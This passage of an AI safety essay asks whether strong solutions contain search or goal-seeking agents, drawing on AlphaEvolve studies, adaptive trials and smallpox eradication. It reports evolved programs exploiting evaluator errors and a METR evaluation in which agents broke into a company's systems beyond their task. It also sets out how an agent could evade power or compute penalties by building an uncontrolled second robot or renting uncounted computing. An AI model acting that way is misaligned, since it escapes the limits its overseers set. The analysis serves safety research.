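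Some tasks do not allow a longer search. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, evolved programs for packing items into bins of size 150. The program must place each item before it receives the next. It scores every bin with enough room and puts the item in the one with the highest score. The starting rule always chose the bin with the least room left over.

Suppose the next item has size 45, and two open bins have 50 and 70 left. The starting rule picks the first bin and leaves a gap of 5, which is useless because no item is smaller than 20. A better rule might pick the second and leave 25. Comparing bins is a one-step search, like that of the chess network that rates every legal move, but how well the program packs depends entirely on the scoring rule. As with search mode, the researchers chose the form of the program, allowing it only to score bins.

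### How the scoring rule decides

To see why the winning programs differ so much, suppose the flood council uses a system like AlphaEvolve to write a program that sets its gates, and tries several scoring rules.

If the council scores programs only on last year's flood, the best program prints the schedule that would have worked best last year. It contains no search and is useless for any other flood. If the council scores programs on 500 unseen forecasts and allows ten minutes for each, a program that compares thousands of schedules will probably win. If it allows only a thousandth of a second, there is no time to compare many schedules, so a well-chosen rule should win.

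Program length also matters. A grid with 11 rows and 21 columns has only 231 entries, so a program can easily store it. In another problem, about probability curves, Georgiev and colleagues found their best answer with a curve of 50,000 steps. AlphaEvolve works on programs of up to several hundred lines, which are too short to list that many values, so the program has to calculate them. A reward for short programs could therefore favor either a formula or a search, depending on whether good answers follow a pattern.

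| Problem | What the score rewarded | What the best programs did |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading out a sum | The best object found in a fixed time | Searched |
| Kakeya sets | Average size over many primes | Followed a formula |
| Grids of zeros and ones | The number of ones in a grid of one size | Printed a stored grid, used a pattern, or searched |
| Particle scattering | Correct answers, then speed or little arithmetic | Calculated directly |
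| Detecting cyberattacks | Few errors | Calculated directly |
| Packing bins | Average result over many unseen sequences | Scored each bin by a rule |

Scoring a program on many cases doesn't always remove the search. It does for Kakeya sets, because one pattern works for a whole family of primes. The 3SAT puzzles that Jonsson and Bäckström used in their proof have no known shortcut of this kind. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, evolved programs that solve them by simulating a physical system that comes to rest only at a solution. On new puzzles with 2,560 variables, their leading program needed a median of about 655,000 steps. The comparison program, whose settings they had tuned, had solved fewer than half of the puzzles after 25 million steps. Both programs have to work through each new puzzle separately. The evolved one was developed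 from a solver that already worked this way, so the experiment doesn't show that the approach would arise by itself.

The scoring rule strongly affects what a program search finds, and so does luck. Zhang and colleagues compared several scoring rules, starting from a program that could solve puzzles with up to 453 variables. Scoring programs by the share of 320-variable puzzles they solved led to no improvement. Another rule used each program's results to predict how much computation it would need on 2,000-variable puzzles. One run with that rule produced a program that could solve puzzles with 2,560 variables, but a second run reached only 640.

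Designing the score takes a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues let programs propose any function, and AlphaEvolve kept finding very irregular functions that got impossibly high scores because of errors in the evaluator's calculations. The search returns whatever scores best, even when it isn't what the researchers wanted.

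### Gradient descent from scratch

An older experiment avoids one weakness of these studies because it used no language model trained on human code. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published AutoML-Zero, a system that evolved machine learning programs from basic mathematical operations such as addition and multiplication.

Every program had three parts. "Setup" ran once at the start. "Predict" received an input and produced a guess. "Learn" ran after each training example and also received the correct answer. The search started with empty programs and made random changes, such as adding or deleting an instruction. It kept copying and changing the programs that predicted best on examples they hadn't trained on.

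Some of the evolved programs used gradient descent, first with a linear formula and later with a small neural network. In the linear case, Predict multiplies the input x by a stored number w. Learn then adds 0.1 × error × x to w, where the error is the correct answer minus the guess. Suppose w = 1, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 3. The guess is 2 and the error is 1, so w becomes 1.2 and the next guess for the same input is 2.4, which is closer to 3.

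The system had no built-in gradient descent, but its design included a component, Learn, that runs after every example and has access to the correct answer, so a program could learn from its mistakes. Without Learn, a learner would have been much harder to evolve. Whether the result contains an optimizer also depends on when run time begins. The program learns from feedback during training (step 3), but afterward only Predict runs, and it is a fixed formula.

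### Programming contests

Heuristic programming contests are another place to look, because entrants choose their own methods. Nobody expects a perfect answer. Each entrant submits a program, the organizers run it on many test cases with a time limit of a few seconds each, and the best total score wins. *ALE-Bench* (2025) collects problems from such contests held by AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. Some of the contests lasted four hours and others more than 200.

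Simulated annealing is one of two kinds of search that are standard in these contests. It repeatedly makes small random changes to a complete solution. It keeps every change that helps, and it keeps a change that makes the solution worse by d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. For example, if a change would make a delivery route 2 km longer, the program accepts it about 61% of the time at T = 4 and about 2% of the time at T = 0.5. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the program get away from solutions that no single change can improve.

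Beam search builds a solution piece by piece and keeps only the most promising partial solutions. If a solution takes 50 decisions with ten options each, there are 10⁵⁰ possible solutions. A beam search that keeps the best 1,000 partial solutions extends them to 10,000 at each step and then cuts them back to 1,000, so it scores about 500,000 partial solutions in total. It may discard a partial solution that looks poor at first but would have led to the best result.

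These contests don't require search, but their rules favor it because the test cases are new to the program and finishing early doesn't raise the score. Counting the winning entries that use either method, by type of problem, would therefore give better evidence than the AlphaEvolve studies of what people choose when they care only about the score. The count would still cover only problems with a clear score and a few seconds of computing time.

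### Is an evolved search better than an ordinary one?

*RadonBench* (Xu, De Loera and colleagues, 2026) bears on how much is gained by evolving a search. It compared five methods on an open problem in geometry, which is to place 11 points with whole-number coordinates in three-dimensional space. However the points are split into two groups, the shapes made by stretching a skin around each group must not overlap at a location with whole-number coordinates. Mathematicians can do this with 10 points but don't know whether it is possible with 11.

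Four of the methods produced full sets of 11 points. The score was the number of whole-number locations where an overlap could occur, so a score of zero would solve the problem. A simple hand-written search, which moves one point by one unit at a time whenever this lowers the score, reached a score of one in 27 of 1,000 attempts. A system like AlphaEvolve started from a program that contained no search method. It reached a score of one after seven rewrites, and its score was still one after 20. The two other methods reached two. The results were the same in four dimensions, where the target is 21 points.

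The evolved programs therefore did no better than a much simpler search. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking the methods, because they had different amounts of computing and covered different ranges of positions. The task may also be impossible, in which case no method could do better than one. The set-up also encouraged search, since each evolved program could call the checker up to 1,000 times.

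Gideoni and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper, giving each method a budget of $20 per problem. Their simplest method, which samples many programs independently from a language model and keeps the best one, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second method, which shows the model some earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores, matched or beat it on six.

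On one minimization problem, all three methods reached 0.3521, compared with an earlier record of 0.3523. After the researchers redefined the problem so that programs could choose from a wider class of functions, all three reached 0.3482, a much bigger improvement. Like the council's gate program, the evolved programs in these projects optimize within limits that people set.

### Removing the confound

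To find out whether search wins by itself, researchers would have to leave the form of the program open. The prompt would describe the problem and the score and say nothing about methods, and the starting program would output a valid but poor answer. They would then vary the scoring rule:

- a time limit of a hundredth of a second or 100 seconds;
- a single case that the program can store the answer to, or many unseen cases;
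- a penalty for long programs, or none.

This gives eight combinations. For each winning program, they would count how many candidate answers it compares at run time, then cut its running time to a tenth and measure how far its score falls. They should also repeat some runs with random edits in place of a language model, as in AutoML-Zero, in case the model writes searches only because human programmers do.

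Counting how many winning programs search at run time would test whether search tends to arise. To test the strong form of the claim, researchers would also need to know how well a program can do without search. They would repeat the experiment, discarding any program that compares candidates at run time. If the best remaining programs scored nearly as well as the original winners, search would be convenient but unnecessary.

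Researchers would have to score the winners of an automated search again on fresh cases to rule out luck. Gideoni and colleagues used automated search to design ways of combining several answers from a language model to the same competition mathematics question. The winning designs had often been lucky in the three trials used to select them. In further trials, they did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

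Ten problems, eight scoring rules, five repeats and both versions would make 800 runs. At $20 each, the language model would cost about $16,000. The problems should include some where events happen while the program runs, such as the job-shop task that Peng and colleagues also used, in which new jobs keep arriving at a workshop with ten machines. Most of the problems people have given AlphaEvolve end with a finished object or a formula, so they can't show whether the best programs would keep adjusting to events.

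## Whether an optimizer inside a solution pursues wider goals

Some of the programs AlphaEvolve wrote compare a huge number of candidates, print the best one and stop. The safety worry is about an agent that keeps acting in the world to achieve a goal. Most people on both sides accept that strong solutions often contain searches (step 2 on the scale). They disagree about whether hard problems also push solutions toward agents (step 4).

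### A search that can only return packings

Suppose the flood council has 1,000 crates of pumps and sandbags and wants the loading order that fits the most into a warehouse. A simulated annealing program can search for that order by repeatedly swapping crates. There are 1,000! possible orders, or about 10²⁵⁶⁸, so a program that found the single best one would have applied about 8,500 bits of optimization.

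That is a lot of optimization. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* guessed that picking out a good plan for something like curing cancer takes between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. But the packing program, like the council's gate program, would never output anything outside its search space, such as a plan to rent a second warehouse, so the amount of optimization doesn't show whether a program is dangerous.

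Four changes would make the program matter outside its task, though none of them is enough alone:

| Change | Example | What the program still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Its actions reach the world | It drives a robot that loads the crates | The robot only carries out packings |
| It has a model of the world | It predicts which stacks will fall over | It uses the predictions only to choose a packing |
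| Its score depends on the world | The council scores it on how fast the pumps reach the river | It can't affect the roads or the drivers |
| It persists | It keeps running, and remembers what worked, from one flood to the next | It only gets better at packing |

If the program has all four, and can send emails and place orders as well as move crates, it is an agent. Renting a second warehouse in January then becomes a good way to score well in March, and so does persuading the council to raise the budget.

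People can supply some of these conditions. If a council consults a planning program every morning and obeys it, as in Soares's fourth kind of oracle output, the council provides the actions and the persistence. Examining the program alone may therefore not be enough to tell whether it pursues wider goals.

### When gaining resources pays

A commenter on Raemon's dialogue argued that chess programs are safe because their search space is fully described, and that a person given the same task has many more options. Someone told to produce the best possible chess, he wrote, would buy a copy of Stockfish instead of studying the game, and would acquire resources if the task were harder. He suggests asking whether it is easier to solve the problem with what you already have or to get more resources first.

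A small model shows how the answer depends on the problem. A system has one machine that can test one drug compound a day. Each day it can either run all its machines or obtain one more. If it spends the first k of T days obtaining machines, it can run (1 + k)(T − k) tests:

| Days available | Tests with the original machine | Most tests possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,550 |

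With two days, collecting extra machines gains nothing, so a system that stops soon has no reason to do it. With 100 days, the best policy spends half its time collecting machines. The best policy is the same whatever the tests are for, so this is a simple case of instrumental convergence.

How much the extra tests help depends on how hard the problem is. If one compound in 20 works, 100 tests find one 99.4% of the time, so running 2,550 can add at most 0.6 percentage points. If one in 10,000 works, going from 100 tests to 2,550 raises the chance of success from 1% to 22%. A solution that acquires no extra resources can therefore be near-perfect only if the problem is easy.

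Obtaining machines is harmless if the system buys them with the laboratory's permission. But a score that counts only successful compounds doesn't penalize stealing them, so if stealing is faster, the best policy steals. The model assumes all four conditions, and that nothing in the score or the rules prevents this. It also describes the best policy, which a real system may not find.

The obvious reply is to leave out one of the conditions, as Drexler does with his bounded services. Another commenter on the dialogue questioned whether even a strong agent would behave this way. He asked why people don't constantly harm each other by carrying out badly aimed plans, if they are good at search and human values are complicated. He thinks this happens, but less than a simple reading of AI safety theory would suggest, because people's goals change in response to other people. Someone who becomes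 vegan at 31 has changed goals, rather than followed a fixed goal that rewarded eating meat until that age. An AI system that comes from training rather than a written objective might also have changing goals, though he says the human case isn't strong evidence that it will.

In 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's systems during a computer-security evaluation, according to a METR report that August. The report shows that agents able to act on real computers can go beyond the task testers meant to confine them to. It doesn't show that the best solution to the task required this, or that the agents had goals beyond the evaluation, since METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

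### Rules that apply to one agent

Another reply is to let the agent act but penalize it for gaining power. Some proposals measure an agent's power by how well it could achieve some other goal if it tried, and penalize changes in that measure. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent can get around the penalty by building a second agent.

In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns one point when any robot first reaches a blue button. Points lose value each turn at a rate he leaves open. At 5% a turn, a point earned after t turns is worth 0.95ᵗ. A red button stands for things the designers don't want the robot to be able to do, and they measure the robot's power by how soon it could reach that button. The robot starts eight turns away, so its power is initially 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, and it is penalized whenever its power rises above that.

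A short corridor to the blue button takes nine turns and runs right beside the red one. A robot standing there has a power of 0.95, which is 0.29 too much. If the designers multiply the penalty by 10, that single turn costs 2.9 points, and the blue button is never worth more than one. The other route takes 28 turns and stays at least eight turns away from the red button. Suppose the robot could also build a second robot in five turns from parts lying nearby:

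| Policy | Turns to the blue button | Value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the short corridor | 9 | 0.63 | More than the button is worth |
| Take the long corridor | 28 | 0.24 | None |
| Build a second robot and send it down the short corridor | 14 | 0.49 | None |

The second robot adds no penalty because the designers measure only how soon the first robot could reach the red button, and the first robot hasn't moved. Building the second robot is the best policy as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

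The result is made worse because the first robot has to make a robot that it can't control. If the second robot obeyed orders, the first could order it to step onto the red button as it went past, and this would count as power. So the first robot assembles the body without legs, installs a program that nobody can easily change, and only then attaches the legs. Under this program, the second robot does nothing until it sees that the first one isn't heading for the red button, and after that it does as it likes within certain limits.

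The limits are real but weak. If the short corridor ran across the red button, the first robot's power would rise as the second approached, because the first could get the button pressed just by waiting. So the second robot can pass the button but not press it, which means a rule against being able to press the button now only forbids pressing it.

With some versions of the penalty, even this limit disappears. One version compares the first robot's power after each action with what it would have been if that robot had done nothing on that turn. The first robot can program the second to wait two turns before acting. It can then switch the second robot on and do nothing forever. From then on the penalty is zero, whatever the second robot does.

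Armstrong considers penalizing losses of power as well as gains, which forces the first robot to keep some control and removes part of the problem. He also considers banning the construction of agents, but that would need a definition of an agent, and he doubts that there is a clean one. For example, the second "robot" could be a boulder that the first one sets rolling past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could do if it chose. Even a perfect ban wouldn't be enough, because the first robot could disable its own ability to turn. It could then walk down the short corridor without penalty, since it could no longer reach the red button.

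Armstrong's example proves that, for these penalties, the best policy can be to create an agent that nobody controls. He assumes that the first robot already meets all four conditions, that building the second takes little effort, and that the first robot discovers this strategy. A penalty covering many goals would be harder to get around, since the second robot would have to leave the first one's prospects for every goal unchanged. He thinks an intelligent agent could still reduce such a penalty, and would build a second agent even if that didn't remove the penalty completely.

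The best fix is probably to apply the rule to what happens, regardless of who causes it. For example, a limit on total flood defense spending also covers spending by any company the flood authority sets up, unlike a limit on the authority's own spending. But such a rule doesn't cover power that an agent has gained and not yet used.

Penalties on computing have the same weakness. In the earlier example of the gate program, a penalty of one point for each hour of computing cut the score of a month's search from 35 to −685. If the program could send the search to a rented computer whose hours nobody counted, it would score nearly 35. A commenter on the dialogue thought that an oracle penalized heavily for thinking would propose ways of connecting itself to an agent that does the thinking, and that one penalized lightly would find a way to win and then add drastic measures to make sure. A program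 that can only output gate schedules can't do either of these things.

### The smallest circuit for a task

The agents discussed so far arise because of the outcome that the score rewards. A daemon, meaning an optimizer with its own goals, might also appear inside a program that only has to predict the next number in a list. It might predict well because only good predictors survive selection, then stop once it can gain something else by doing so.

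Selecting for efficiency might prevent an optimizer inside a solution from pursuing wider goals. In *Open question*, Paul Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon, meaning an optimizer with goals of its own. He suspected not. Suppose a circuit uses 1,000 gates to work out whether it should predict well and 10,000 gates to make the prediction. Replacing the first part with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that predicts just as well and cannot switch to predicting badly.

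This is hard to prove. The natural method would be a procedure that takes any circuit containing a daemon and returns a smaller one without it. But a circuit can be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could tell which gates to remove, so a proof would have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving a practical way to find it.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that for some tasks the smallest circuit probably does end up running a daemon. His argument has five steps:

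1. Take a large set of learning tasks, such as "here are some labeled photographs, so label this new one".
2. A circuit could store a ready-made rule for each task. Suppose each rule takes a million gates, while a circuit that can learn any of the rules from the examples takes a billion. With more than 1,000 tasks, the learner is smaller.
3. The smallest learner doesn't have to produce the smallest rules. It might, for instance, look for simple rules that fit the examples, and a simple program can be a daemon.
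4. Suppose that this happens on at least one of the tasks.
5. Combine all the tasks into one big task, in which the input also indicates which of the original tasks to do. The smallest circuit for the big task is the learner, and on that one input it finds a daemon and runs it.

The learner itself solves each problem as well as it can. But selecting for a small circuit makes the learner small without making it select for small circuits in turn. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee" and thinks varied environments could easily produce it.

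A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses any fact about deception or search. It shows that whatever is wrong with the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is also wrong with the smallest circuit for some single task, because a set of tasks can be relabeled as one. So the argument depends entirely on steps 2 and 4. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than his use of it, but said that the story about learning makes those steps plausible.

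Another commenter disputed step 2, arguing that people use machine learning to recognize photographs because they don't know how to write the rule down. The smallest circuit is the smallest one that exists, whether or not anyone could find it, so it could contain the right rules without having to learn them. Hubinger replied that storing rules takes too much space when there are enough tasks. For the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve, he would be surprised if anything beat a method like gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a lookup table would lose on an unlimited set of tasks, but still expected a collection of good heuristics to beat a general learner.

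The gate count supports Hubinger on step 2 if the tasks have little in common beyond being learnable. Step 4 has much less support, because he gives no example of a task on which the smallest learner produces a daemon. Christiano also doubted that his question mattered much in practice, because real training methods favor simple programs as well as fast ones.

### The simplest program that predicts the data

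Christiano worries more about simple programs. In 2016 he argued that if someone predicts the future by giving the most weight to the shortest programs that fit the past, agents might end up controlling the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length.

The method is named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It gives every possible program a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so a program that is 10 bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. To predict what comes next, it adds up the weights of the programs that have matched the data so far. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) notes that nobody can actually do this, because the weights aren't computable, and that the weights also depend on the choice of programming language, although different choices lead to the same predictions given enough data.

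Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the world where someone uses this method Predictoria. A short program simulates another universe, Adversaria, where a civilization has evolved. Its inhabitants want to influence other universes, so they run copies of simple worlds like Predictoria. Each copy of Predictoria matches the original exactly until an important decision, when they change what happens. A program that runs Adversaria and reads out one of these copies fits all the past data, but its next prediction is whatever Adversaria's inhabitants choose.

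The weight each kind of program gets depends on its length. Suppose the true program needs 500 bits for Predictoria's laws and starting conditions and 300 more to point to the camera whose readings the method is predicting, a total of 800. If Adversaria needs 700 bits for its laws and 95 to point to the right copy, its program is 5 bits shorter and gets 97% of the weight. If its laws need 10 bits more, its share falls to 3%, and nobody knows any of these lengths to within 10 bits.

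Adversaria has two advantages. First, the true program must use bits to locate an observer, because the method allows for data from anywhere in a universe, such as the inside of a star or a dust cloud, whereas Adversaria's inhabitants copy only worlds where someone is making decisions. Second, they can make many copies. Wei Dai, replying to an earlier post of Wyeth's, imagined a civilization with the same physics as ours that runs a trillion copies. Each would carry about as much weight as the real world, so together they would count as much as a program 40 bits shorter.

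Wyeth at first saw no error here. If the best method of reasoning leads us to conclude that we are probably in a simulation, then perhaps we should believe it. He changed his mind because the method doesn't account for the fact that its user must be somewhere inside the world, so it treats data from a robot's camera as a strange coincidence that needs explaining. Adversaria would explain the coincidence, but we don't need that explanation because we know that only observers make predictions. He compares inferring Adversaria in this way to arguing "I think, therefore God exists."

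He still expects the argument to fail in practice, because too much has to go right. Adversaria has to be simple but able to evolve intelligent life quickly, since pointing to a very late time takes extra bits. Its inhabitants need a great deal of computing power, and they have to care about universes they can never visit. The users in Predictoria have to work out roughly what Adversaria's inhabitants want. Each important moment that passes without interference also rules out the programs that predicted interference then. Wei Dai replies that the inhabitants can restart the copies from the latest untouched state, but Wyeth thinks that important moments eventually become rare enough for the method to learn that nobody is interfering.

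One commenter proposed a version that someone could in principle run, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Its total error can exceed that of any predictor in that range by at most roughly the predictor's length in bits. Someone replied that this limit applies to the total, not to each prediction. If the best honest predictor is 500 bits long, a daemon could predict perfectly for years and then be wrong once, by up to 500 bits, when it matters most. The replier said he might pay $400 for an explanation of how such limits rule out daemons.

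Another objection is that the users could refuse to be influenced, which would leave Adversaria's inhabitants with no reason to make copies. But the users would have to recognize the influence to refuse it, and to them it would look like an ordinary belief about the world.

Critics also disagree about how much depends on Solomonoff's method. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks a more general argument can replace it. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong index updated in February 2026, lists ten posts on the subject, the most recent by Wyeth.

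As it stands, the argument proves little about solutions that someone could actually build. It shows that agents might dominate the predictions of an ideal method with unlimited computing power, if Adversaria's program is short enough. But no buildable predictor can run a whole universe until a civilization evolves. A time limit also rules out exact simulations of our own universe, so any program that predicts well within the limit will use approximations. That program might also be a learner that finds its own predictors, in which case Hubinger's argument about small circuits is relevant again.

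### Adding the conditions one at a time

The practical question is how much performance a system loses when it lacks one of the four conditions. If a system with no persistence, or with a fixed list of actions, does almost as well as an agent on a hard problem, people can have strong solutions without the wider goals. If it does much worse, competition will push developers to add the missing condition.

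Researchers could measure this in a simulated laboratory like the one with the testing machines. They would switch each condition on or off, which gives 16 versions, and train a system on the score alone in each version, with easy and hard problems and with projects of 2, 10 and 100 days. In every run they would record whether the best system obtained machines in a way the instructions didn't mention, and how far the best score fell when they blocked that. The arithmetic predicts almost no difference on short or easy projects and a large one on long, hard ones. It doesn't predict whether training would find the policy of collecting machines, so that needs an experiment.

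The same laboratory could test Armstrong's trick. In one version, the rules would limit how many machines the system itself may own, and in another they would limit how many anyone may own on its behalf. The system could set up a second system in either version. If it did so mainly in the first, rules that cover outcomes would be worth the extra trouble to enforce.

Experiments would help less with hidden daemons. Researchers can find the smallest circuit by exhaustive search only for tiny tasks, and a circuit that learns is probably far too large to find this way. They would need either a proof that the smallest learner never produces a daemon or an explicit set of tasks on which it does. For the simplest-predictor argument, the useful result would be a theorem that limits the size of any single mistake by a time-limited predictor, rather than the total size of its mistakes.

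## A worked case: a request to cure a disease

The usual example in this debate is curing cancer, which nobody has done. To see what a good answer to such a request contains, we have to look at diseases people have made more progress against, such as smallpox and COVID-19. These were probably easier than cancer, so they are only a rough guide.

The request has several parts, and the best-known solutions to them are at different steps on the scale:

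| Part | A strong solution | Step | What adapts at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The sequence of an mRNA vaccine | 0 | Nothing |
| Action in the body | Immune cells that compete to bind the virus | 3 | The patient's immune system |
| Testing | A trial with fixed groups, or one that shifts patients toward the better treatment | 1 or 3 | A statistical rule |
| Delivery | Finding smallpox outbreaks and vaccinating around them | 4 | Health workers and agencies |
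| Discovery | AI programs that propose drugs for a company to test | 1 or 2 for the programs, 4 for the company | The company's staff |

### One day of design

A coronavirus enters cells using its spike protein, which changes shape in the process. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for making the spike, so the immune system can learn to recognize it. Ideally, the immune system encounters the spike in the shape it has before infection. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, explain that researchers had already found a way to hold the spike in that shape by changing two of its amino acids. The same approach worked for the MERS virus and two other coronaviruses.

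The genome of the new virus became public on January 10, 2020. Within 24 hours, researchers had made the same two changes to its spike on a computer, without running new experiments to check them. Production for human use began within five days, and the first human trial started on March 16, 66 days after the genome's release.

The finished sequence doesn't react to anything, so it is at step 0, like the bottle cap. The researchers who produced it were optimizers, and they had spent years comparing versions of the protein. A much better designer could have saved at most one of those 66 days, though it might have saved far more time in the years before. Corbett and colleagues want similar groundwork for the 24 other virus families known to infect people.

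Structure-prediction programs such as AlphaFold can speed up that groundwork by predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. The predicted shape is another fixed output of an optimizer, and the program doesn't need to run an experiment or act on the world to produce it.

### The search inside the body

The vaccine works by setting off a search that nobody has to design. B cells are immune cells that make antibodies, and different B cells make different ones. After an injection:

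1. B cells whose antibodies stick to the spike, even weakly, start to multiply.
2. Some of them form clusters in the lymph nodes called germinal centers. With help from another type of immune cell, the genes for the binding part of their antibodies mutate at a high rate, as *COVID-19 vaccine development* describes.
3. Cells compete to go on to the next stage, partly on how strongly they bind. Those that stay in the germinal center go through more rounds of division and collect more mutations.
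4. The winners become plasma cells, which release antibodies, or memory cells, which can respond quickly to a later infection.

Suppose that the best cells in each round bind twice as strongly as the best in the round before. After ten rounds, the best cells bind about 1,000 times as strongly as the best starting cells.

According to *Single-cell analysis of the adaptive immune response to SARS-CoV-2 infection and vaccination*, the germinal centers lasted at least six months in some vaccinated people. *Imprints of somatic hypermutation on B-cell receptor immunoglobulins post-infection versus post-vaccination* studied 81 people who had caught the virus in 2020 and tested 25 of them again a week after vaccination. Soon after infection, many of the multiplying B cells had unmutated antibody genes. Vaccination led to more mutation, which is evidence that the vaccine had set off the search.

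The process varies its candidates, keeps those that do well and stores the results, so it is at step 3. It also deals with part of Soares's problem about plans too large to write down. Nobody could list the best antibody for every future variant of the virus, but the vaccine doesn't need such a list because the body develops and keeps improving its own antibodies.

The immune system can't pursue a goal outside the body, but it can still do harm. Older inactivated-virus vaccines against measles and RSV, a virus that infects the lungs, have been linked to worse illness in vaccinated children who later caught the disease. To check for this problem, Corbett and colleagues gave some mice vaccine doses too small to protect them fully, then infected them, and saw no sign of it.

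### Trials that react to results

A standard trial follows a fixed rule (step 1). Every patient has the same chance of getting the new treatment rather than the old one, and the protocol specifies beforehand what result will count as success. A response-adaptive trial changes the chances as results come in (step 3). In 1933 William Thompson proposed giving each new patient the new treatment with a probability equal to the probability, given the results so far, that it is the better one.

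Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, simulated 10,000 trials for each of several methods. The old treatment worked for 25% of patients and the new one for 35%. The table shows the average number of successes and how often the worse treatment got more patients than the better one by a margin of over 10% of all patients in the trial.

| Method | Successes, 200 patients | Many more on the worse treatment | Successes, 654 patients | Many more on the worse treatment |
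|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 60 | 6.9% | 196 | 0.5% |
| Thompson's method | 65 | 13.7% | 220 | 4.2% |
| A method that aims for a calculated split | 61 | 0.3% | 199 | 0% |
| Everyone gets the better treatment | 70 | 0% | 229 | 0% |

The last row is impossible in practice, because nobody knows beforehand which treatment is better. It is an upper limit, so reacting to results can raise the number of successes by at most 17% here, and the adaptivity gap is small. Thompson's method achieves about half of that gain in the small trial and nearly three-quarters in the large one. But it is more likely than assigning patients with equal chances to give most of them the worse treatment, because a few lucky early results can shift later assignments toward that treatment.

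The third method protects the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. It aims to give the new treatment to a share of patients equal to

√p₁/(√p₀ + √p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates of the old and new treatments. For 25% and 35%, that is 54%, or about 354 of 654 patients. It is safe, but it adds only about three successes.

Power matters because most of the people a trial helps are treated after it ends. Suppose 100,000 later patients will get whichever treatment the trial favors. If the trial detects the difference, about 10,000 more of them will recover. Thompson's method gains 24 successes in the larger trial, but losing a quarter of a percentage point of power would mean about 25 fewer recoveries among the later patients. Robertson and colleagues report simulations by other statisticians in which Thompson's method and its variants had less power than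 assigning treatments with equal chances to the same number of patients.

The best-known early adaptive trial went badly for a different reason. In 1985, doctors tested ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on critically ill newborn babies. They assigned treatments by drawing balls from an urn and changed the mix after each result. Eleven babies got ECMO and lived, and one got the usual treatment and died. If the urn started with one ball for each treatment and gained one for the more promising treatment after every result, it would have held 13 balls for ECMO and one for the usual treatment after those 12 results. A comparison with a single baby persuaded few people, and other doctors ran a second trial in which the chance of getting each treatment was fixed. Statisticians were wary of adaptive trials for the next 20 years.

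The case for adapting is stronger when there are many treatments to compare. I-SPY 2, a cancer trial, drops drugs that do badly, adds new ones as they appear, and adjusts patients' chances of getting each drug according to the biological markers of their tumors. Robertson and colleagues cite two studies in which adaptive methods had more power than trials that drop treatments at scheduled reviews, provided that only one treatment worked. In another study, with five groups of patients, common adaptive methods were much less likely to pick a superior treatment than giving patients an equal chance of each treatment. Some statisticians still advise against adapting at all. Whichever method a trial uses, the part that adapts is a formula for choosing among treatments that people have listed.

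### Finding smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. *Smallpox eradication*, a paper written as the campaign was ending, estimates that there were 10 to 15 million cases in 44 countries in 1967. In December 1976 there were two known active cases.

The original plan was mass vaccination, with a target of 80% of the population. Suppose each patient would infect five others if nobody were protected. If people mixed evenly, vaccinating 80% would reduce that to one, and the disease would die out with slightly higher coverage. Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, says that a World Health Organization (WHO) committee raised the target to 100% in 1964 because it assumed that smallpox was highly contagious and would reach any unprotected group.

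High vaccination coverage didn't always stop smallpox. In the Nigerian city of Abakaliki, 33 people caught it after a survey found that 88% of people had been effectively vaccinated. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* (Cohen, 2019) reports that in 1969 more than 95% of Central Java's 23 million people had received the vaccine, but the province recorded over 1,700 cases, nearly all of them among people the campaign had missed. Teams in some countries had raised their totals by repeatedly vaccinating schoolchildren, who were easy to reach. Like the programs that exploited errors in AlphaEvolve's evaluator, these teams did well on a score that didn't measure what the organizers wanted.

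The alternative came from a shortage. In early 1967, William Foege, who was leading the work in eastern Nigeria, found an outbreak before his main vaccine supply had arrived. He asked medical missionaries in the area to use the little they had on people who had been close to patients, and the outbreak soon ended. In the fall of 1968, the American program in West Africa made this its main strategy:

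- Teams showed pictures of smallpox in markets and schools and asked who had seen anything like it.
- They isolated patients, usually at home, and traced the people who had been near them.
- They vaccinated those people, preferably within three days of contact, and watched them for symptoms.
- They then vaccinated a second ring of people around the first, in case they had missed someone.

This worked because smallpox spread slowly. Patients rarely infected more than three others, mostly people who had long, close contact with them. The disease caused a rash that anyone could recognize, and patients weren't infectious for the first few days of fever. In India, less than 1% of villages had the disease at any one time.

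Eastern Nigeria stopped smallpox transmission in five months after vaccinating 750,000 of its 12 million people, about 6%. Mali succeeded with 51% vaccinated. *Smallpox eradication in West and Central Africa* (Foege, Millar and Henderson, 1998) reports that the region's last cases occurred in May 1970, much sooner than the organizers had expected.

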